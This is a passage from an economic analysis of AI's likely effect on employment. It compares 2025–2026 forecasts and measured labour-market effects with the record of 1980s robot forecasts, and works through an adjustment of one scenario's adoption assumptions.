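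Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues asked 69 economists for forecasts, along with AI specialists, members of the public and "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate predictions). The economists expected AI to advance substantially by 2030 but the economy to stay close to its past trends. They gave a 14 percent chance to a "rapid" scenario, in which AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. If this happened, they expected labour force participation to fall from 62.6 percent to 59.1 percent in 2030 and 55 percent in 2050, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. They attributed about half of the decline by 2050, or 10 million jobs, to AI. Only about 3 percent of the experts invited completed the survey, so their views may not be typical.

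In September 2026, Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, published *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026). The paper models scenarios in which AI affects only cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office jobs), which employ 62 percent of American workers. By the start of 2030, employment in these occupations is 0.5 percent lower than in mid-2026 in the modest scenario, 3.9 percent lower in the substantial one and 21.5 percent lower in the extreme one. Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the scenarios and do not call them predictions.

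The Boston Consulting Group rated the tasks in about 1,500 kinds of job. Emerson, Kropp and colleagues (2026), in *AI Will Reshape More Jobs Than It Replaces*, found that AI could automate at least 40 percent of the tasks in 43 percent of American jobs. They then judged whether AI would replace or assist workers in those jobs, and whether cheaper work would attract more customers. They concluded that AI would reshape 50 to 55 percent of jobs within two to three years and could eliminate 10 to 15 percent, or 16 to 25 million jobs, in about five years or perhaps later. These figures estimate technical potential, reduced to allow for higher demand. The calculation leaves out how many firms will adopt AI, and Emerson and colleagues say that it is not an unemployment forecast.

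The best-known high forecast came in May 2025, when Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years and push unemployment to 10 to 20 percent. This is a personal judgement about job losses, not an estimate of technical potential, although "could" leaves its probability unclear. Tawil also quotes him as willing to "bet pretty strongly against" new jobs fully replacing the lost ones.

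| Projection | Target date | Main figure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | about 2034 | +0.07 points a year in productivity growth | Expected productivity, not jobs |
| Economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues | 2030 | Participation of 59.1% if AI progress is rapid | Expected outcome in a scenario with a 14% chance |
| Korinek and colleagues | 2030 | 0.5–21.5% fewer cognitive jobs | Outcomes of scenarios without probabilities |
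| Emerson and colleagues | about 2031 or later | 10–15% of jobs eliminated | Technical potential, adjusted for demand |
| Amodei | about 2030 | 10–20% unemployment | Possible job loss, by personal judgement |

The low end of Amodei's range is close to the 11.9 percent unemployment in the extreme scenario of Anthropic's own economists. To get that result, they had to assume that AI would fully automate 27 percent of all work by 2030 and that no new tasks would appear for people. The high end of his range, 20 percent, is well above the unemployment in any of their three scenarios.

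### Measured effects in 2025 and 2026

The clearest sign of harm comes from American payroll records. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) uses monthly data to September 2025 from ADP, the country's largest payroll software provider. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI fell by 16 percent relative to others, after accounting for firm-wide changes, while employment of more experienced workers was stable. The losses were concentrated in occupations where AI automates work instead of assisting people, and the result held when technology companies were excluded.

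The 16 percent decline is relative to less exposed jobs, so young people's employment in exposed jobs may have fallen by more or less than 16 percent. For example, if their employment in less exposed jobs grew by 10 percent, a fall of about 8 percent in exposed jobs would give the same figure. The comparison also cannot show whether young people who missed out on exposed jobs found other work.

Similar evidence came from France in October 2026, when Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues reported in *Generative AI* that permanent hires of young people had fallen more in occupations where AI could most easily do or assist with the work. Fewer contracts were ending too, and firms that used AI heavily had about the same total employment as others. Dauth and colleagues found much the same in Germany, where robots reduced openings for young people more than they threatened existing workers.

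Other studies find little change. Humlum and Vestergaard found a similar decline among young workers in Denmark, but according to Karger and colleagues it was not closely linked to whether their employers had adopted generative AI. Gimbel and co-authors found that the mix of American occupations had remained broadly stable. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) uses government survey data for June to August 2026, when new graduates look for work. Recent graduates' unemployment rate had not spiked compared with earlier summers, and had not risen significantly relative to that of older graduates or young people without degrees. The rate was almost two percentage points higher when it included people who wanted a job but were not searching, but this broader rate had not risen significantly either.

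These results can all be right. If a graduate who cannot find work as a programmer takes a job in a shop, employment falls in an exposed occupation without unemployment rising. Young people in exposed jobs are also a small part of the workforce, so serious job losses among them could have little effect on the national total. But the Danish result is a good reason to doubt that AI caused the whole decline. If it had, the losses should have been largest at the firms that used it.

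Evidence on pay is less consistent. Edlich and Slok (2026), in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, a paper from the investment firm Apollo, compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025. They report a 6.7 percent decline in real wage growth in occupations highly exposed to AI after 2023 and no detectable effect on employment. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found adjustment mainly through employment instead of pay. Edlich and Slok found the largest effects among the lowest earners, whose pay had risen unusually fast after the pandemic, so some of the slowdown may have been a return to normal.

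Broady and colleagues found that occupations well suited to AI gained jobs and pay between 2019 and 2024. That is useful evidence that exposed occupations need not shrink, but for most of the period few employers used generative AI.

The effects have been much larger in online freelancing. *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) reports that demand on freelancing platforms fell by 20 to 50 percent for skills that AI can easily replace, such as writing and translation, while demand for AI-related work rose. A client can stop hiring a freelance translator without dismissing anyone or reorganising an office. Freelancing may therefore show AI's effects without the usual delays, although freelancers are too few to represent the whole workforce.

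### AI forecasts that were too low

Recent AI forecasts have mostly erred in the opposite direction from robot forecasts. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with about 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it most, and AI experts also expected too little. Only company leaders were generally too optimistic. Todd estimates that what they expected in six months usually took six to 18 months.

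Most of the items Todd scored measure capability. For example, Todd predicted that AI would answer 32 percent of the questions on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94 percent by September. Another item measured revenue. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annual revenue by the end of 2026, but the two companies had reached an annual rate of $100 billion by July.

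The scored item closest to measuring adoption was the share of work tasks that AI assists with. Most forecasters expected it to be 4 percent by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7 percent. None of the scored items was about job losses, but Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on employment or GDP by this point.

The scoring is therefore strong evidence that forecasters underestimated AI's abilities, weaker evidence that they underestimated its use, and no evidence that they underestimated its effect on jobs. It also covers a short period, and the American robot forecasts for 1990 looked too cautious in 1985, a year before the boom ended.

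### Which robot errors carry over

Estimates of what AI could do are as easy to mistake for forecasts as estimates of what robots could do were. Tawil cites a study which found that GPT-4, with suitable software, could speed up more than half the tasks of over 46 percent of workers. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues point out that such measures of AI exposure ignore the costs, laws and habits that determine how quickly firms adopt a technology. Korinek and colleagues estimated that 14 percent of all work was within AI's practical reach in mid-2026 and assumed that people used AI for a tenth of that work, which would mean that AI did or assisted with only 1.4 percent of the total.

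That is much lower than Todd's 5.7 percent for the end of 2025, partly because Korinek and colleagues count rarely used tasks as zero and give half weight to tasks where AI assists a person. Robots were easier to count, and nobody has an equivalent of their operational stock for AI, so forecasts of AI adoption will be harder to check.

Firms also seem to be reorganising slowly, as they did with robots. Census figures cited by Korinek and colleagues show that 18 percent of American firms used AI in late 2025. These firms employed 32 percent of workers, so large employers were ahead, as they were with robots. In controlled experiments, AI raised productivity by 20 to 60 percent, but del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found gains of only 15 to 30 percent in field experiments at workplaces. They also found that traditional companies often changed little about how they organised work, even when individual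 employees became more productive.

Holding output fixed would be reasonable for some occupations but not others. Emerson and colleagues contrast software engineers with call centre workers. Companies want far more software than they can afford, so cheaper programming can lead them to order more. The number of software engineers kept growing after ChatGPT appeared in 2022. But customers do not call a helpline more often because each call costs the company less, so if AI handles half the calls, the company needs fewer people.

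AI forecasters could also overlook job losses outside the occupations that AI affects directly, as early robot forecasters overlooked losses outside the factory. The model by Korinek and colleagues omits the possibility that displaced workers will spend less, which would cost other people their jobs. If AI had the same knock-on effects in cities that depend on office work as robots had in American factory towns, even the substantial scenario would underestimate local losses.

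Today's forecasters could also blame AI for job losses that have other causes. ChatGPT was released in late 2022, while American interest rates were rising rapidly and technology companies were ending a period of heavy hiring. A fall in young programmers' employment after that could reflect all three. Broady and colleagues also point out that Meta and Oracle cut staff in 2026 while increasing their spending on AI. A company that dismisses people to pay for data centres has cut jobs because of AI, but AI has not necessarily taken over their work.

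Forecasters of the 1980s overestimated how many jobs robots would create, but current research tends to leave new jobs out. According to del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, no academic study had systematically tried to predict which new occupations AI would create. Tawil notes that 60 percent of American jobs in 2018 were in occupations that did not exist in 1940, so omitting new occupations could make a long-range forecast far too pessimistic.

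### Why AI could spread faster than robots

A factory had to buy, install and program each robot, but an office worker can start using AI with a web browser. Industrial robots took more than sixty years to reach 5 million, while OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, less than four years after ChatGPT's release.

AI is also becoming cheaper much faster than robots did. The research group Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given score on AI tests had been falling about 13-fold a year. American robot prices took nine years to fall by half to two-thirds, and the drop did not produce a boom, partly because most of the cost was in installation. Someone still has to connect AI to company records, check its work and take responsibility for mistakes. If the cost of that work does not fall, a cheaper model will make less difference than one would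 expect from its price.

AI covers far more kinds of work than industrial robots did. Factory operatives were about 8 percent of the American workforce in the early 1980s, while cognitive occupations now employ 62 percent. A slow start in one industry would therefore slow AI adoption overall less than the car companies' cutbacks slowed robot adoption.

The most important difference may be what happens to people after AI takes over their work. Robots left many tasks that only people could do, including most of the new ones that appeared as industries grew. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated that new tasks roughly kept pace with automated ones in the United States from 1947 to 1987, and replaced about half of them from 1987 to 2017. If AI can learn a new task as quickly as a person can, firms may never need to hire people for it. Amodei similarly argues that earlier machines affected particular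 industries and still needed operators, whereas AI threatens junior workers in many fields at once and is quickly overcoming its weaknesses.

In Germany, growth in business services made up for the factory jobs lost to robots. AI could automate some of those services, which is a reason to be cautious about applying the German result to AI. Such automation has not happened on a large scale yet, and physical work, legal responsibility and a preference for dealing with people may protect many jobs.

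The survey by Karger and colleagues suggests that these are the right questions. It found that experts disagreed about the long-run economy mainly because they expected different effects from very capable AI, and less because they expected it to arrive at different times. The robot record is evidence about those effects, though robots could do much less than such AI.

### Adjusting one projection

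The substantial scenario by Korinek and colleagues is a good one to adjust because it states its assumptions separately. A simplified version of their calculation has four factors:

**Net work displaced = capability × adoption × share automated × (1 − new tasks)**

Capability is the share of all work that AI can affect. Adoption is how much of that work people actually use AI for. The share automated is the proportion of those uses in which AI replaces a person instead of assisting one, and so measures displacement per use. New tasks are the number of tasks created for people for each task automated. For 2030, the scenario gives:

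**30% × 40% × 75% × (1 − 0.25) ≈ 6.8% of all work**

In the model, workers then spread out over all the work that remains. Most of that is cognitive too, so only 38 percent of the displaced labour has to leave cognitive occupations. Since these occupations began with 62 percent of all workers, their employment falls by:

**6.8% × 38 ÷ 62 ≈ 4.1%**

This is close to the 3.9 percent in the full model, which also includes gradual adjustment and the labour saved when AI assists people. Emerson and colleagues count 165 million American jobs, about 103 million of them in cognitive occupations, so a 4.1 percent fall in cognitive jobs means 4.2 million fewer of them.

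The same scenario could produce very different headlines, depending on which figure is reported. Gross displacement, before counting new tasks, is 9 percent of all work, equivalent to about 15 million jobs. Cognitive occupations lose a net 4.2 million jobs. Unemployment rises by only 0.8 percentage points, or about 1.4 million people, because most people who leave cognitive occupations find other work by 2030.

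The robot record is most useful for the adoption factor. The scenario assumes that AI adoption will rise from 10 percent in mid-2026 to 40 percent at the start of 2030, which is growth of 49 percent a year. The American robot stock grew almost that fast in the early 1980s, but its growth averaged about 24 percent a year from 1982 to 1990. At that rate, AI adoption would reach about 20 percent by the start of 2030. Halving the scenario's figure is also in line with the usual error in robot forecasts, since six of the seven forecasts that were too high were at least double the outcome.

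The table shows this adjustment alone and together with changes to the other factors.

| Assumptions for 2030 | Capability | Adoption | Share automated | New tasks per automated task | Fall in cognitive jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substantial scenario | 30% | 40% | 75% | 0.25 | 4.1% (4.2 million) |
| Adoption halved | 30% | 20% | 75% | 0.25 | 2.0% (2.1 million) |
| Adoption halved, new tasks at the 1987–2017 rate | 30% | 20% | 75% | 0.5 | 1.4% (1.4 million) |
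| Adoption halved, greater capability | 50% | 20% | 75% | 0.25 | 3.4% (3.5 million) |
| Adoption halved, other factors from the extreme scenario | 50% | 20% | 90% | 0 | 5.4% (5.6 million) |
| Adoption 43% higher | 30% | 57% | 75% | 0.25 | 5.8% (6.0 million) |

The last row assumes that the scenario underestimates adoption by as much as forecasters underestimated AI-assisted work in Todd's comparison. That underestimate is for a single item over a short period, so it is weak support for such a large increase. The robot ratio is also weakly supported, since it comes from a handful of forecasts, some of them well known because they were extreme.

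Halving adoption halves the job loss only if everything else stays the same. In the fifth row, the loss is larger than in the original scenario even though firms use AI for half as much of the work it can do. A forecaster who halved adoption because of the robot record but changed nothing else could still underestimate job losses if AI improved faster than expected and created no new tasks for people. Hunt and Hunt's forecast for 1990 probably had a similar combination of errors.

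The case for a discount is much stronger for the estimate by Emerson and colleagues, because they did not account for adoption. If firms used AI for 40 percent of the work it could do, their estimate of 10 to 15 percent of jobs would fall to 4 to 6 percent, and at 20 percent adoption it would fall to 2 to 3 percent. These figures are rough and apply to the AI of early 2026. The estimate of technical potential could also be too low, because it leaves out future breakthroughs and most robots.

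AI company leaders' forecasting record is more relevant to Amodei's forecast than the record of robot forecasts. Todd found that, over short periods, the developments these leaders predicted took one to three times as long as they expected. If that holds for Amodei's forecast, his five-year deadline would fall between 2030 and 2040. But Todd's finding comes mostly from forecasts of what AI would be able to do. Employers would still have to adopt it and cut jobs, so even 2040 could be too early.

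### The case for making no adjustment

Several current forecasters already allow for slow adoption. Korinek and colleagues chose adoption rates slower than the recent spread of AI models, partly because earlier technologies had spread much more slowly. The economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues expected little change by 2030 for similar reasons. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that they cited gaps of several decades between the spread of electricity, cars and personal computers and the resulting gains in productivity. Lowering these forecasts again to allow for slow adoption would count the same evidence twice.

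Robots may also be the wrong comparison. Office technology is closer to what AI does, and official forecasters underestimated the jobs it would displace when they failed to foresee the decline in secretaries' jobs. Lowering their forecasts of job losses because robot forecasts had been too high would have made that error worse. One occupation does not establish a general rule, but AI forecasters have no obvious reason to give the record on robots more weight than the record on office technology.

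AI now has its own forecasting record, and it shows that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI's capabilities and revenue. A direct record is normally better evidence than an analogy with another technology, but the forecasts in question are about jobs. On jobs, the people who expected little change by 2026 have been right so far.

The argument against double counting is the most convincing of the three. It justifies leaving the economists' survey and the adoption rates in Anthropic's scenarios as they are, while treating the scenarios' other assumptions as uncertain in both directions. It does not apply to projections that ignore adoption or assume it will be almost immediate.
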